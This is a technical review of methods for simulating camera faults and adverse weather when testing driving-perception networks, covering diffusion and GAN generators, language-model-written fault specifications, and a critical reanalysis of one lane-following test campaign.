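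Edge-conditioned generation uses an outline drawing of the original frame as an extra input. ControlNet is a common way to add such inputs to a diffusion model. Baresi and colleagues use it to blend the protected road with its new surroundings. They add some noise to the whole inpainted picture, then denoise it with the original edges as a guide. The outlines stay roughly in place while colours and textures can change, but stronger denoising can still damage the road.

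Edge maps are also poorly suited to some kinds of weather. Thick fog should hide distant outlines, but the edge map pushes the network to keep them. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem with snow and puddles, which add shapes and reflections missing from a clear-weather edge map.

Unpaired translation usually relies on an older type of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network makes pictures, another tries to distinguish them from real ones, and training improves both. CycleGAN learns from two separate collections, such as sunny streets and rainy streets, without needing the same street in both. It trains one generator *G* to add the rain and another, *F*, to remove it, with a penalty when the round trip changes the picture:

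$$F(G(x)) \approx x$$

This discourages the network from discarding the scene. But *G* could still shift a lane marking if *F* learned to shift it back, so the round trip does not guarantee that labels stay correct.

A trained CycleGAN is faster than a diffusion model because it processes a picture in one pass instead of many. Baresi and colleagues therefore train a CycleGAN to imitate their diffusion pictures and use it inside the simulator. Its pictures are also more consistent from one frame to the next than the diffusion model's.

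### Generated snow and generated mud

Testers used GANs to simulate bad weather well before diffusion models became common. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used UNIT, an image-translation method similar to CycleGAN, to turn sunny highway footage into snow and heavy rain. An earlier tool, DeepTest, drew rain as lines over the picture. Zhang and colleagues objected that a tester cannot tell whether an error on such unrealistic pictures comes from the driving model or from the test itself.

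They took sunny frames from a public dataset by the online education company Udacity, and 1,000 frames each of snow and rain from YouTube videos. They manually removed frames that showed windscreen wipers. After training UNIT, they gave the sunny frames and their translated versions to three steering models. They assumed that the weather should not change the steering angle much. This method, called metamorphic testing, checks a relation between two outputs, so it does not require knowing the correct angle.

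A frame counted as inconsistent if the two angles differed by more than a set limit. In the rain, with a limit of 10°, the model Autumn had 5,279 inconsistent frames, Chauffeur had 710 and Rwightman had 656. Raising the limit to 40° reduced Chauffeur's count to 71 and Rwightman's to zero, but Autumn's stayed at 5,279.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it lacks a component for using the history of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is that the generated rain flickered, since UNIT translates each frame separately. Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent movement between frames, so any flicker would have registered as movement. Zhang and colleagues also judged picture quality by eye, so their counts may include frames in which UNIT had altered the road.

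Other researchers used GANs to add lens dirt to images. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) generated extra dirty-lens images to train a dirt detector for car cameras. CycleGAN changes the whole image, although mud on a lens covers only part of it. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) then addressed this problem, which diffusion models share.

Their solution was to keep the mud and throw away the other changes. CycleGAN makes a muddy version *I*ₛ of the clean picture *I*, and another network marks the mud in a mask *m*, whose edges they blur. They then combine the two pictures:

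$$\hat{I} = (1-m)\,I + m\,I_s$$

Wherever *m* is 0, the original pixel remains. The mask also records where the dirt is, so nobody has to outline it by hand. A second version, DirtyGAN, creates the mask first by blending the compressed forms of two real dirt patterns. Such masks could also be animated to imitate moving dirt.

Adding 8,000 generated pictures to 8,000 real ones raised a dirt detector's accuracy on real dirty lenses from 74% to 92%. A detector trained only on generated pictures reached just 47%, so the generated pictures were useful as an addition to real ones but a poor replacement for them. The score of a network that assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or car, fell from 56.6% on clean pictures to 34.8% on pictures with generated dirt.

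The same way of combining pictures also works with a diffusion model, since the tester can generate a muddy frame and keep only the mud. It works less well for water. Uřičář and colleagues did not expect their first version to handle raindrops smoothly, and noted that another group used the whole image to model the reflections in a drop.

### Weather across a whole clip

Newer generators can process a whole video clip at once. Ning and colleagues adapted one to add or remove bad weather in driving videos. Almost no real videos show the same drive in both sun and snow, so the team made artificial clear-weather versions of real bad-weather clips and trained the model to turn these back into the real clips. It learned effects that are hard to write as formulas, such as tyre splashes, wiper movements and reflections on a wet road.

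The model starts from pure noise and takes the original clip as an additional input, so it has no strength setting like the one described above. Ning and colleagues warn that altered lanes would invalidate the original driving labels. To discourage such changes, they outline lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians before and after translation and reward the model when the outlines overlap.

This reward is calculated without a weather prompt because rain or snow can hide a lane marking, which would lower the overlap even if the marking had not moved. But the reward then measures only how well the model preserves a scene when it isn't asked to change the weather, so a tester still has to check the road in the snowy version.

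*FrozenDrive* (2026) also generates driving scenes at night and in rain and snow. Its weather score measures how closely the front-camera picture matches 100 written descriptions of the requested conditions. A high score is evidence that the picture looks rainy, but it provides little information about the position of a lane marking.

### Matching the method to the fault

Diffusion models are most useful when a fault's appearance depends on the scene. Rain makes asphalt reflective, snow settles on roadsides, and dusk changes the light on every surface. Imitating these effects together would take many formulas.

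Faults in the camera's electronics are usually simpler. The encoder compresses each patch of 64 pixels into four numbers, so a single dead pixel may not survive. A prompt for "dead pixels" also gives no control over which pixels fail. Similarly, a tester needs to set the standard deviation of sensor noise, which a prompt for "grainy" cannot do. Banding is a pattern of stripes, and a short formula can set their spacing and contrast exactly. Pasandideh and Rettberg use diffusion for a long list of faults that includes dead pixels, banding and lens distortion, but direct image processing would give more control over all three.

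*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) creates lens distortion by warping dashcam frames with a map of where each pixel moves. A tester can apply the same map to the lane labels. A diffusion model can produce a picture that looks distorted, but it does not supply this map.

A single picture also has no timing, so the tester imitates a frozen camera by repeating an earlier frame. To imitate a camera crash, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) replaces the affected frames with black ones. Neither method needs an image generator.

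A diffusion model that edited each frame separately could put the mud in a different place each time. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* instead keeps the same dirt pattern throughout a sequence. For moving raindrops, *PerturbationDrive* gives each drop a position, size and speed, then updates them as the drop slides down the glass.

Many recent test sets still use such direct methods for lens faults and weather. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025), for example, provides driving scenes with droplets, glare and dense fog, each at five levels. It uses a distance map for fog and a particle system for rain streaks, although it uses diffusion to restore the damaged pictures.

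The following table gives a reasonable starting point for each fault:

| Fault | Method | What the tester can control directly |
|---|---|---|
| Wet roads, snow cover, dusk | Diffusion or video translation | The prompt and guidance, but no physical severity |
| Fog | Distance formula | Visibility in metres |
| Mud | Generated dirt inside a mask | Its position, shape and duration |
| Raindrops on the lens | Drop model with movement | Size, speed and number of drops |
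| Glare | Light-source model, or diffusion for reflections | Position and brightness with the light-source model |
| Dead pixels, noise, banding | Image processing | Pixel positions, noise level or stripe spacing |
| Lens distortion | Warp map | The displacement of every pixel |
| Frozen, missing or late frames | Changes to the frame sequence | Start, duration and delay |

Testers can also combine methods, as Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do for pictures of building sites in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*. They add fog with the distance formula and create night scenes with CycleGAN-Turbo, a newer relative of CycleGAN. For rain and snow, InstructPix2Pix changes the sky and surfaces, and a separate program draws streaks or flakes in three layers.

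They make the heavy-rain picture by adding more streaks and haze to the light-rain picture, without running the diffusion model again. Both pictures therefore contain the same redrawn scene, so any difference in a detector's results between them comes from the added rain and haze. Their light-snow and heavy-snow pictures use different prompts and guidance scales, so other parts of the scene may also differ.

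Duong and colleagues copy the original object boxes to these weather pictures because the image coordinates have not changed. This is safe for the fog formula but less certain for InstructPix2Pix, which can alter a worker or an excavator.

Physical units also make fog levels easier to compare. Duong and colleagues define heavy fog as a visibility of 300 to 500 metres. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses the same optical formula with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Even its thinnest fog is denser than Duong and colleagues' heavy fog on building sites. This would be hard to tell from the prompts "light fog" and "heavy fog".

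As with fog and mud, the order matters when a test combines generated snow with a dead pixel. The tester should generate the snow first and then set the pixel to black, because the encoder may lose a dead pixel that is already in the frame.

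## What does a language model add by writing the fault specifications?

Someone has to choose and describe each fault before any method can produce the faulty picture. Engineers usually do this by hand, which takes longer as the fault list grows. Language models can do some of the writing. Pasandideh and Rettberg, for example, had the model GPT-OSS write 10,000 fault descriptions. This clearly saves labour, but a longer list does not necessarily cover more kinds of fault. The benefit depends largely on which parts of the specification the model writes and which an engineer still has to supply.

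### One fault in three forms

Testers ask language models to write a free-text description for an image generator, a structured record for a fault-injection tool, or a program that runs the whole test. In the following invented example, a lorry splashes muddy water onto a car's front camera.

As free text:

> A lorry has just splashed a car's front camera on a wet two-lane road. Brown, half-transparent streaks cover the lower right of the picture and almost hide the lane marking.

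As a structured record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Mud on the lens |
| Location | Front camera, lower-right quarter of the picture |
| Onset | 4.0 seconds after the start |
| Duration | 6.0 seconds |
| Severity | Mud blocks 60% of the light |

As a test program, in simplified code:

```
load scenario "following a lorry", seed 42
for each camera frame at time t:
    if 4.0 <= t < 10.0:
        add mud mask 17 to lower-right quarter, opacity 0.6
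    send frame to lane model
stop at t = 20.0, or when the car leaves its lane
```

The free text describes the mud's appearance in some detail, but it gives no start time or duration and uses "almost hide" instead of a number. An image generator may turn it into two quite different pictures if run with two different random seeds. The record is easier to repeat exactly, but it works only if the injection tool has a routine for mud on the lens. A model that writes records is therefore limited to fault types that someone has already programmed. The program also specifies the traffic and the condition that ends the run.

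Mistakes in a fault specification are easier to catch when it is written as a record or a program than as a sentence. An image generator will return a picture for almost any sentence, even one describing a fault that no camera could have. Software can reject a record with a missing field or a negative duration, and a program with a syntax error will not start. But these checks do not establish that a fault is realistic or worth testing, since a program can run without errors and still put the mud over the sky.

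### From written requirements to sensor faults

Car developers already have functional safety requirements, which state what a vehicle must do when something goes wrong and can suggest faults to test. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) used language models to turn such requirements into fault tests. One example requires that if a vehicle's speed data become uncertain, it stay at least five metres behind the vehicle ahead. To test this, an engineer has to disturb the speed sensor.

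The language model first classifies a requirement as concerning a sensor or an actuator (a part that acts on the vehicle, such as a brake). It then receives a list of the available parts and marks each with a 1 (inject a fault) or a 0 (no fault). For the following-distance requirement, the speed sensor gets a 1 and the other four sensors get a 0. Each test can have at most two faulty parts.

The team had 134 requirements, 97 about sensors and 37 about actuators. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best at sorting them into these two groups and got 90% right, compared with 72% for always answering "sensor". Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 88%. GPT-4o also had the best F1 for picking the faulty sensor, at 97.5%, and got 93 of the 97 sensor requirements (95.9%) completely right. The team did not score this step on the actuator requirements.

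They also removed two sensors from the list to see whether the models would still inject faults into them. The correct answer to a requirement about a missing sensor was an empty record, and the best model in this trial, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 97.7%. In the main trial, however, Phi-4 scored zero when the prompt contained eight worked examples, because the prompt was too long for the model and its answers no longer followed the required format.

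These scores are good for 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do better, but the task is mostly reading comprehension. Abboush and colleagues print two example requirements, and both mention the affected parts or their data, so the model only has to match them to the list. The model's record contains no onset, duration or severity, and an engineer sets the time of the fault.

The time at which a fault is injected can determine the test result. The team ran some of the tests on a hardware-in-the-loop system, in which the software runs on its real embedded computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data. With a delay in the accelerator-pedal signal, the vehicle ran acceptably for the first 120 seconds, but its engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds. An engineer who injected the delay only in the first two minutes would have missed the problem.

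None of the five sensors on the list is a camera. The method could extend to one, since a car might be required to warn the driver when mud blocks its front camera. The model could then mark the camera with a 1, but someone would still have to decide how much mud to add and where. A speed sensor fault, such as an offset or a delay, is a one-line formula applied to a single changing number, while a camera fault also needs a position in the picture and an appearance.

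Starting from requirements also limits the tests to hazards that somebody has written a requirement for. The method is therefore useful for checking that every requirement has a test, but less useful for finding faults that nobody has thought of.

### From a fault record to a working test

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to write the test program. The model receives a working scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and a record of the fault's type, start and severity. It then rewrites the scenario to include the fault. The engineer still chooses the fault, so the model does the programming but doesn't contribute new ideas for what to test.

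The scenarios run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the driving software runs on an Nvidia Jetson, a small embedded computer. The faults include late or missing camera frames, misaligned sensors, and flipped bits in the processors. The pictures stay clean, so these tests do not cover mud or fog.

Without tuning or correction, many of the generated programs did not work. For a modular driving system, which has separate parts for perception, planning and control, 68% of the programs compiled and 81% of those ran successfully, so about 55% of all the programs ran successfully. Some of the failed programs had syntax errors, and others placed two vehicles in the same spot or created a traffic deadlock.

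To improve the model, Yuan and Kurdahi used 600 combinations of a scenario and a fault. They ran each generated program on the hardware and compared it with a reference test that engineers had prepared by hand. A second AI model, which can process video, scored both recordings for features such as the road environment and vehicles cutting in. Each feature *i* got a confidence score *c* between 0 and 1. A program failed the comparison if any feature differed from the reference by more than a set threshold τ:

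$$|c_i(V_{\text{ref}}) - c_i(V_F)| > \tau_i$$

Here *V*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference video and *V*<sub>F</sub> is the video of the generated test. The program also had to make the driving measurably worse, for example by causing a near-collision or interrupting a manoeuvre, without simply freezing the traffic. If it failed either check, the language model received a list of the problems and rewrote the program. Yuan and Kurdahi then trained the model on the 600 corrected programs so that it could write new ones in a single attempt.

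In a test on 200 other combinations, 96% of the programs for the modular system now compiled and 93% of those ran, so about 89% passed both stages. For PilotNet, a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, the share passing both stages rose from about 53% to 85%.

The average agreement between the video features also rose, from 0.45 to 0.89 for the modular system. This increase is weaker evidence than the compilation rate because the same features had guided the corrections in the training set. The experiments use only a few driving situations, so many of the 200 test combinations are probably new pairings of familiar scenarios and faults.

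Requiring a visible effect on the driving introduces another bias. When a fault had too little effect, the feedback could call for a more severe one or a different start time. This is reasonable when looking for weaknesses, but it means the model learned only from faults that cause trouble.

Yuan and Kurdahi also checked whether the generated tests led to the same conclusions as the handmade ones. These are the shares of successful drives by the modular system when the camera lost 10% of its frames:

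| Manoeuvre | Handmade tests | FaultGene tests |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 94% | 92% |
| Tight turn | 89% | 86% |
| Overtaking | 55% | 62% |

Both sets rank the manoeuvres in the same order, which was the aim. An engineer could use either one to decide that overtaking needs attention first. The success rates are less dependable. In overtaking, the drive failed 45% of the time in the handmade tests and 38% in the generated ones, so FaultGene underestimated the failure rate by about a sixth. At frame losses of 1%, 2% and 5%, it overestimated the rate by about two percentage points each time. A tester therefore could not correct the difference with a constant.

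Both sets also show that flipped bits do the most harm in the control software and the least in perception. This does not mean that camera faults are harmless, because a flipped bit in a perception program is a different fault from a damaged image.

### Where the 72-fold saving comes from

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene prepares tests 72 times faster than an engineer. They assume that each fault type takes an engineer 12 hours and FaultGene 10 minutes. The 12-hour figure was not measured in a timed trial.

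Running the tests takes just as long as before. Each run needs 2 minutes of setup and 10 minutes of driving, or 0.2 hours in total. For *R* runs and *K* fault types, the times in hours are:

$$T_{\text{manual}} = 0.2R + 12K, \qquad T_{\text{FaultGene}} = 0.2R + \frac{K}{6}$$

For 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, the whole campaign would take 440 hours with specifications written by hand and 203 hours with FaultGene, which makes it about 2.2 times faster. With 10,000 runs and the same 20 fault types, the totals would be 2,240 and 2,003 hours, a saving of only 11%.

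The result also depends heavily on the assumed 12 hours. If an engineer could adapt an old script in 2 hours, preparation would be 12 times faster instead of 72, and the 1,000-run campaign would shrink only from 240 to 203 hours. The estimate excludes building the reference tests and tuning the model, which a team would have to do before saving any time.

Comparing FaultGene with a simple template would show how often a language model's flexibility is necessary. The record already contains the fault type, start and severity, and ordinary software can insert these values into a prepared program. A language model has more to offer when the scenario must change to suit the fault, for example by moving another car so that the frames go missing halfway through an overtake.

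### Letting the model suggest the faults

A language model can widen coverage only if it influences which faults the campaign includes. It does so in LOFT, a 2025 tool by Guangdong You and colleagues, where two language-model stages supply the starting points for a genetic search over 17 fault types in five modules of a driving system. A genetic search runs a batch of tests, keeps the highest-scoring ones, mixes and alters them to make the next batch, and repeats. *Search-Based Software Engineering and AI Foundation Models* (Sartaj, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to combine search algorithms with large AI models, cites LOFT.

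Good starting points are valuable because driving tests are slow. Sartaj and colleagues note that a search may need tens or hundreds of thousands of trials, and that only 1,440 one-minute trials fit in a day. On FaultGene's hardware, where each run takes 12 minutes, the limit is 120 a day. If a tester allows 17 fault types, 20 start times, 10 durations and 5 levels of severity, there are 17,000 possible single faults. Testing them all would keep one test rig busy for 142 days, even before combining any.

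LOFT found over 90% more critical faults than its baselines. The language model and the search produced this result together. Running the same search from random starting points would show how much the language model contributed.

The number of critical faults is also a poor measure of their variety. If a car brakes too late when its camera frames arrive half a second late, it will probably do so at 0.51 and 0.52 seconds as well. A search can count these as three critical faults even though it has found only one weakness.

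### Does a longer list cover more faults?

Language models can plausibly widen coverage. They are trained on far more text than one engineer could read, probably including published lists of camera failures. They can also connect a fault to a situation that a fixed list may not include, such as a lorry splashing mud onto the lens during overtaking.

But a long list can repeat itself. "Dense fog", "thick mist" and "a road in heavy fog" count as three descriptions, although an image generator may produce much the same picture from each. To estimate the real variety, a tester can sort the descriptions into fault types and calculate an effective number of types:

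$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the list that belongs to type *i*. If 26 types are equally common, the effective number is 26. Now take an invented list of 10,000 descriptions in which five kinds of bad weather each account for 16%, and the other 21 types share the remaining 20% equally. All 26 types are present, but the effective number is only 7.7. Adding another 10,000 descriptions in the same proportions would not change it.

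A list may also leave out faults that people rarely write about. Fog and rain appear in many descriptions of driving, while failed correction of coloured fringes appears mostly in technical papers. Yet this fault was among the most damaging in Ceccarelli and Secci's experiment. A tester can reduce the problem by giving the model a published taxonomy and asking for examples of every entry. Faults known only from a manufacturer's private repair records would still be missing.

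The form of the specification can exclude faults too. A description of a picture cannot express a wrong checksum or a missing end-of-frame marker, because neither has a definite appearance. Free text also doesn't reliably show how often a fault occurs, which limits any safety claim based on the list of faults.

A fair test of coverage would compare three fault lists of equal length: one from a language model, one from experts and one drawn at random from the possible fault settings. The tester would apply all three to the same frames, driving model and injection method, and count the different kinds of failure each list exposed. If the random list did as well as the language model's, the language model's choice of faults would have added little. If the language model's list exposed failures that the experts' list missed, it would have widened coverage, even if it produced no more failures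 in total.

### A comparison from cloud software

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reports a similar comparison, using programming mistakes instead of camera faults, on OpenStack, a software system for operating cloud data centres. ProFIPy, a tool that follows rules written by experts, made some of the faults, for example by omitting a function call or passing a wrong value. Two language models trained on real bugs, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote the others.

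At first sight, the language models did better. Their faults caused an observable failure in 44 of 79 runs (56%), compared with 21 of 43 (49%) for the expert rules. But the methods had not all changed the same parts of the software. De Rosa and colleagues therefore also compared the 37 functions that all three had changed, including 20 in Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines:

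| Result on shared functions | Expert rules | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any observable failure (37 functions) | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Crash at start-up (20 Nova functions) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Silent failure (20 Nova functions) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The overall advantage mostly disappeared, but the kinds of failure still differed. The language models caused more crashes, which are easy to notice, while the expert rules caused more silent failures, in which the software reports success although the result is unusable. The numbers are small, but they support using both methods, because a tester who replaced the expert rules with a language model would have found fewer silent failures, which are the hardest to detect.

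This distinction also matters for cameras, since a vehicle can detect a missing picture more easily than a misleading one. A useful comparison of camera-fault lists would therefore count these two outcomes separately. It would also test every list on the same frames, since a list tested on harder frames could look better for that reason alone.

DeepSeek and Qwen also produced different outcomes in the same functions, so a fault list depends partly on which model wrote it. De Rosa and colleagues gave the models up to three attempts at each function and dropped the function if none produced a usable fault. The results therefore cover only the faults that passed this check.

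The models in this comparison had trained on 5,007 real programming bugs, each paired with the corrected code. A general language model writing camera faults would usually lack comparable examples, because recordings of broken cameras are scarce, and would have to rely mainly on written descriptions. A manufacturer could reduce this disadvantage by training a model on its own repair records and the pictures from the cameras that failed.

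## What did a complete campaign on a lane-following model find?

In April 2026, Pasandideh and Rettberg, at Hamm-Lippstadt University of Applied Sciences in Germany, published a campaign that tested a lane-following network for a small robot. A language model wrote the fault descriptions, a diffusion model turned them into pictures, and the network had to find the lane in them. The network did worse in simulated fog, rain and poor light. The paper reports that error rose by up to 99%, but that figure does not fit its other results, and the true rise was probably less than half as large.

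### From 796 frames to 350,751

Pasandideh and Rettberg collected the 796 colour frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, on a physical track with a JetBot, a small robot that has a camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer. The frames cover two tasks, lane following and obstacle detection, so the lane model probably learned from fewer than 796.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 then redrew the real frames with the faults, using the roughly 10,000 fault descriptions from OpenAI's GPT-OSS as prompts. The language model's output also set the denoising strength. Finally, the network CLIP scored how well each picture matched its description, and a filter removed pictures that scored below a threshold.

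The result is VisionFault-350K, a dataset of 350,751 pictures, or about 440 for every original frame. Azarafza and Pasandideh released it on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, in February 2026.

The paper gives two different counts of the faults, about 10,000 descriptions in the main text and 460 scenarios in the abstract. The smaller number fits the dataset better, since applying 460 scenarios to all 796 frames would give 366,160 pictures, only 4% more than the dataset contains. The CLIP filter may have removed the extra pictures, but the paper gives neither the threshold nor the share of pictures rejected.

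Knowing that share would help a reader judge the test. If the filter rejected very few pictures, it may have let through some with hardly any fault. If it rejected half the fog pictures, it would have kept mainly those with the most obvious fog, making the test harder than the descriptions suggest. Whatever the share, CLIP checks only whether a picture looks foggy, so it could pass one in which the lane has moved.

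### What the lane model scored

The lane model is a ResNet18, a common image-recognition network with 18 layers, adapted to output the horizontal and vertical position of the lane centre in the frame. Pasandideh and Rettberg trained it only on clean frames, for 150 passes through the training set.

They report two main measures. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared error (MSE), so large misses count heavily. R² compares the squared error with the natural spread of the correct answers:

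$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

Here Var(*y*) is the variance of the correct lane positions. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average position scores 0.

On clean frames not used in training, the network reached an R² of about 0.85, short of the 0.94 target. Pasandideh and Rettberg attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of the task with so little training data. The network's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, fell below 0.001 on the training frames but stayed near 0.011 on the others. They call this gap mild, but it is more than tenfold and suggests that the network partly memorised its training frames.

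They then tested the network on folders of faulty pictures and reported the results for low light, rain and fog. The mildest and worst folders in their summary both contain fog:

| Measure | Clean frames | Mildest fog folder | Worst fog folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | about 0.85 | about 0.835 | about 0.755 |
| RMSE | about 0.105 | about 0.181 | about 0.209 |
| Predictions within 0.10 of the correct position | not given | 44.5% | 31.0% |
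| Predictions within 0.20 | not given | 75.2% | 66.2% |

Across all three families, R² ranged from 0.755 to 0.840 and RMSE from 0.180 to 0.209. The network usually still found roughly where the lane was, with 66% to 75% of predictions within 0.20 of the true value.

These distances are on a normalised scale, and the paper does not give their size in pixels. A distance of 0.10 is about 11 pixels if the scale runs from −1 to 1 across the frame, or about 22 pixels if it runs from 0 to 1. The paper does give pixel errors for nine foggy frames, which range from 2 to 52 pixels (23% of the frame's width). The largest errors came from frames in which fog hid the lane markings almost completely, so a person might have struggled with them too.

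The 31.0% figure should be compared with the share of clean predictions within 0.10 of the correct position, which the paper reports only as "most". If that means more than 50%, the share fell by at least 19 percentage points in the worst folder, while the loss in the mildest fog folder could be as small as 6 points. The average clean prediction was 0.125 away from the correct position, so the network often missed the 0.10 mark even without a fault.

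The dataset also has folders for dead pixels, camera banding, overheating, lens distortion, motion blur and many other faults, but Pasandideh and Rettberg say they left these out of the results for clarity. The published scores therefore cover only weather and lighting, and do not show how the network performs with a defective camera or whether the three chosen families are typical. An average over every family would have helped. *LanEvil*, a 2024 benchmark of lane detectors that Pasandideh and Rettberg summarise, gives one for 14 kinds of misleading road scene, such as shadows and tyre marks. Accuracy fell by 5.37% on average, and shadows reduced it the most.

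### Did the error really double?

The 99% figure comes from comparing the clean RMSE of 0.105 with 0.209 in the worst fog folder. Since RMSE roughly doubles, the squared error roughly quadruples. With the same correct answers, an R² of 0.85 would then fall to about 0.41, but the paper reports 0.755.

The mildest fog folder has the same problem. Its R² is almost as good as the clean one, which implies a rise in RMSE of about 5%, but the reported rise is 72%.

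Rearranging the formula for R² gives the variance of the correct positions that each pair of figures implies:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1 - R^2}$$

$$\text{Clean: } \frac{0.011}{0.15} \approx 0.073 \qquad \text{Worst fog: } \frac{0.209^2}{0.245} \approx 0.178$$

Fog does not move the lane, so the two variances should be about equal if the frames and the scale are the same. But the variance for fog is 2.4 times as large as the other.

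One possible explanation is that the clean RMSE averages the horizontal and vertical errors, while the fault RMSE combines them into a single distance. For horizontal error *e*<sub>x</sub> and vertical error *e*<sub>y</sub>, the two versions are:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left(\frac{e_x^2 + e_y^2}{2}\right)} \qquad \text{RMSE}_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left(e_x^2 + e_y^2\right)}$$

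The combined version is always larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The clean baseline for 0.209 would then be √(2 × 0.011), or about 0.148, and the rise would be about 41%.

The average clean distance of 0.125 supports half of this explanation. The root mean square of a set of distances is never smaller than their average, so 0.105 cannot be the combined figure for the same predictions, although 0.148 could be. The fault results cannot be checked in the same way because the paper does not define its overall RMSE.

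The explanation also accounts for only part of the gap. Doubling the clean variance gives 0.147, still below the 0.178 from the worst fog folder and the 0.199 from the mildest. The clean and faulty tests may have used different sets of frames, with lane positions more spread out in the faulty ones. If the spread were the same in both tests, R² alone would imply an RMSE for the worst folder about 28% above the clean one.

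This recalculation is not in the paper, and nobody has confirmed the explanation. Pasandideh and Rettberg could confirm it or rule it out by running one script on the clean and faulty versions of the same frames. Until then, a rise of roughly 30% to 40% in the worst folder fits their results better than 99%, though that is still a substantial loss of accuracy.

### Why did "slight" fog score worst?

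The folder with the highest error is FOG_SLIGHT_015. FOG_VARIABLE_010 has about the same RMSE, and the mildest fog folder is FOG_SIMULATION_007. The abstract attributes the 31.0% result to fog conditions, and the conclusion attributes it to "the most severe fog scenarios", although the highest-error folder is labelled "SLIGHT".

The most likely reason is that the word "slight" had little effect on the image. The language model chose the denoising strength separately for each scenario, and a high strength could have changed the track a lot even with a mild prompt. The random seed may also have produced thicker fog than the prompt described. Alternatively, the fog may have been thin, and the generator may have caused the error by moving or erasing a lane marking.

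Publishing the strength for each folder would help separate these explanations. A tester could also measure the contrast between the lane marking and the track in each picture. If the pictures in FOG_SLIGHT_015 have low contrast, the fog is thick despite the folder's name. If the contrast is normal, the tester should check whether the marking has moved.

Chance may also affect these results. If the lane test used a fifth of all 796 frames, or about 159, a score of 31% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Even 159 is a generous guess, because some frames belong to the obstacle task. When a tester compares many folders and reports the worst, bad luck will often have made that folder's result look worse. Small differences, such as an RMSE of 0.209 for fog against 0.206 for the worst rain folder, therefore mean very little.

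### How much of the loss came from the generator?

The clean baseline uses original camera frames, while every faulty frame was redrawn with Stable Diffusion. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the fault with the effect of the redrawing. To separate them, a tester would need to redraw the clean frames with the same strengths and seeds but without asking for a fault.

If the corrected baseline RMSE of 0.148 is right and the redrawn clean frames had, for example, an RMSE of 0.175, then redrawing would account for 0.027 of the 0.061 rise in the worst fog folder, and the fog for only 0.034. The campaign did not test redrawn clean frames as a control, so the real split is unknown.

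It is unclear from the published figures how much of the error comes from redrawing the images. The worst folders for low light, rain and fog have almost the same RMSE, at 0.204, 0.206 and 0.209. We might expect such different conditions to do different amounts of harm, so the similarity could mean that much of the error comes from the redrawing they share. But the best R² under faults is 0.840, very close to the clean 0.85, which suggests that redrawing alone does little damage, at least in some folders.

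Research on other generated pictures gives some reason for concern. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained image classifiers on pictures from thirteen generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, and tested them on real photographs. Overall shapes in the generated pictures were fairly reliable, but texture and fine detail, the category that a lane marking a few pixels wide falls into, were much less so. The evidence is indirect because these generators made whole pictures from text, without starting from a real frame.

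A newer generator might not help. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on pictures from newer models generally did worse on real photographs, even though the pictures looked better and matched their prompts more closely. The newer models also produced less varied pictures, so their fog might vary less.

Even if a control left the scores unchanged, the network might be reaching the same answer from different parts of the picture, such as the edge of the track when it can no longer detect the lane marking. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check this. A program adjusts the pixels of a picture in small steps until the network's output shifts by a set amount, then keeps the smallest adjustment that was enough. The pixels that changed most show which parts of the picture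 the output depends on. Doing this for a real picture and its synthetic counterpart gives two maps, which the program compares square by square.

Safaei and colleagues tried the method on a steering model and two networks that mark out the road and the lane lines. They used real street scenes from KITTI and matching pictures made by ten versions of a diffusion generator. Close agreement between a network's outputs on the real and synthetic pictures was a poor predictor of whether the maps agreed. They limit this finding to their own pictures, generators and networks. The method would suit the JetBot model well, because it could show whether the network still relies on the lane when it scores an R² of 0.84 in mild fog.

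### A lookup table for the robot

The campaign is also meant to let the robot look up how risky its current conditions are as it drives. Its Jetson computer is too small to run a language model or an image generator during the drive, so Pasandideh and Rettberg run both beforehand on larger computers and save the results in a lookup table.

According to the paper, the table stores each fault description with its pictures and CLIP scores. Uncompressed, 350,751 pictures of this size would take about 53 gigabytes, so a practical version would probably leave them out. The CLIP scores would not help the robot much, since they measure how well a picture matches a text, and the robot needs the lane model's expected error under each fault. The introduction mentions saving predictions of this kind, but the description of the table does not include them.

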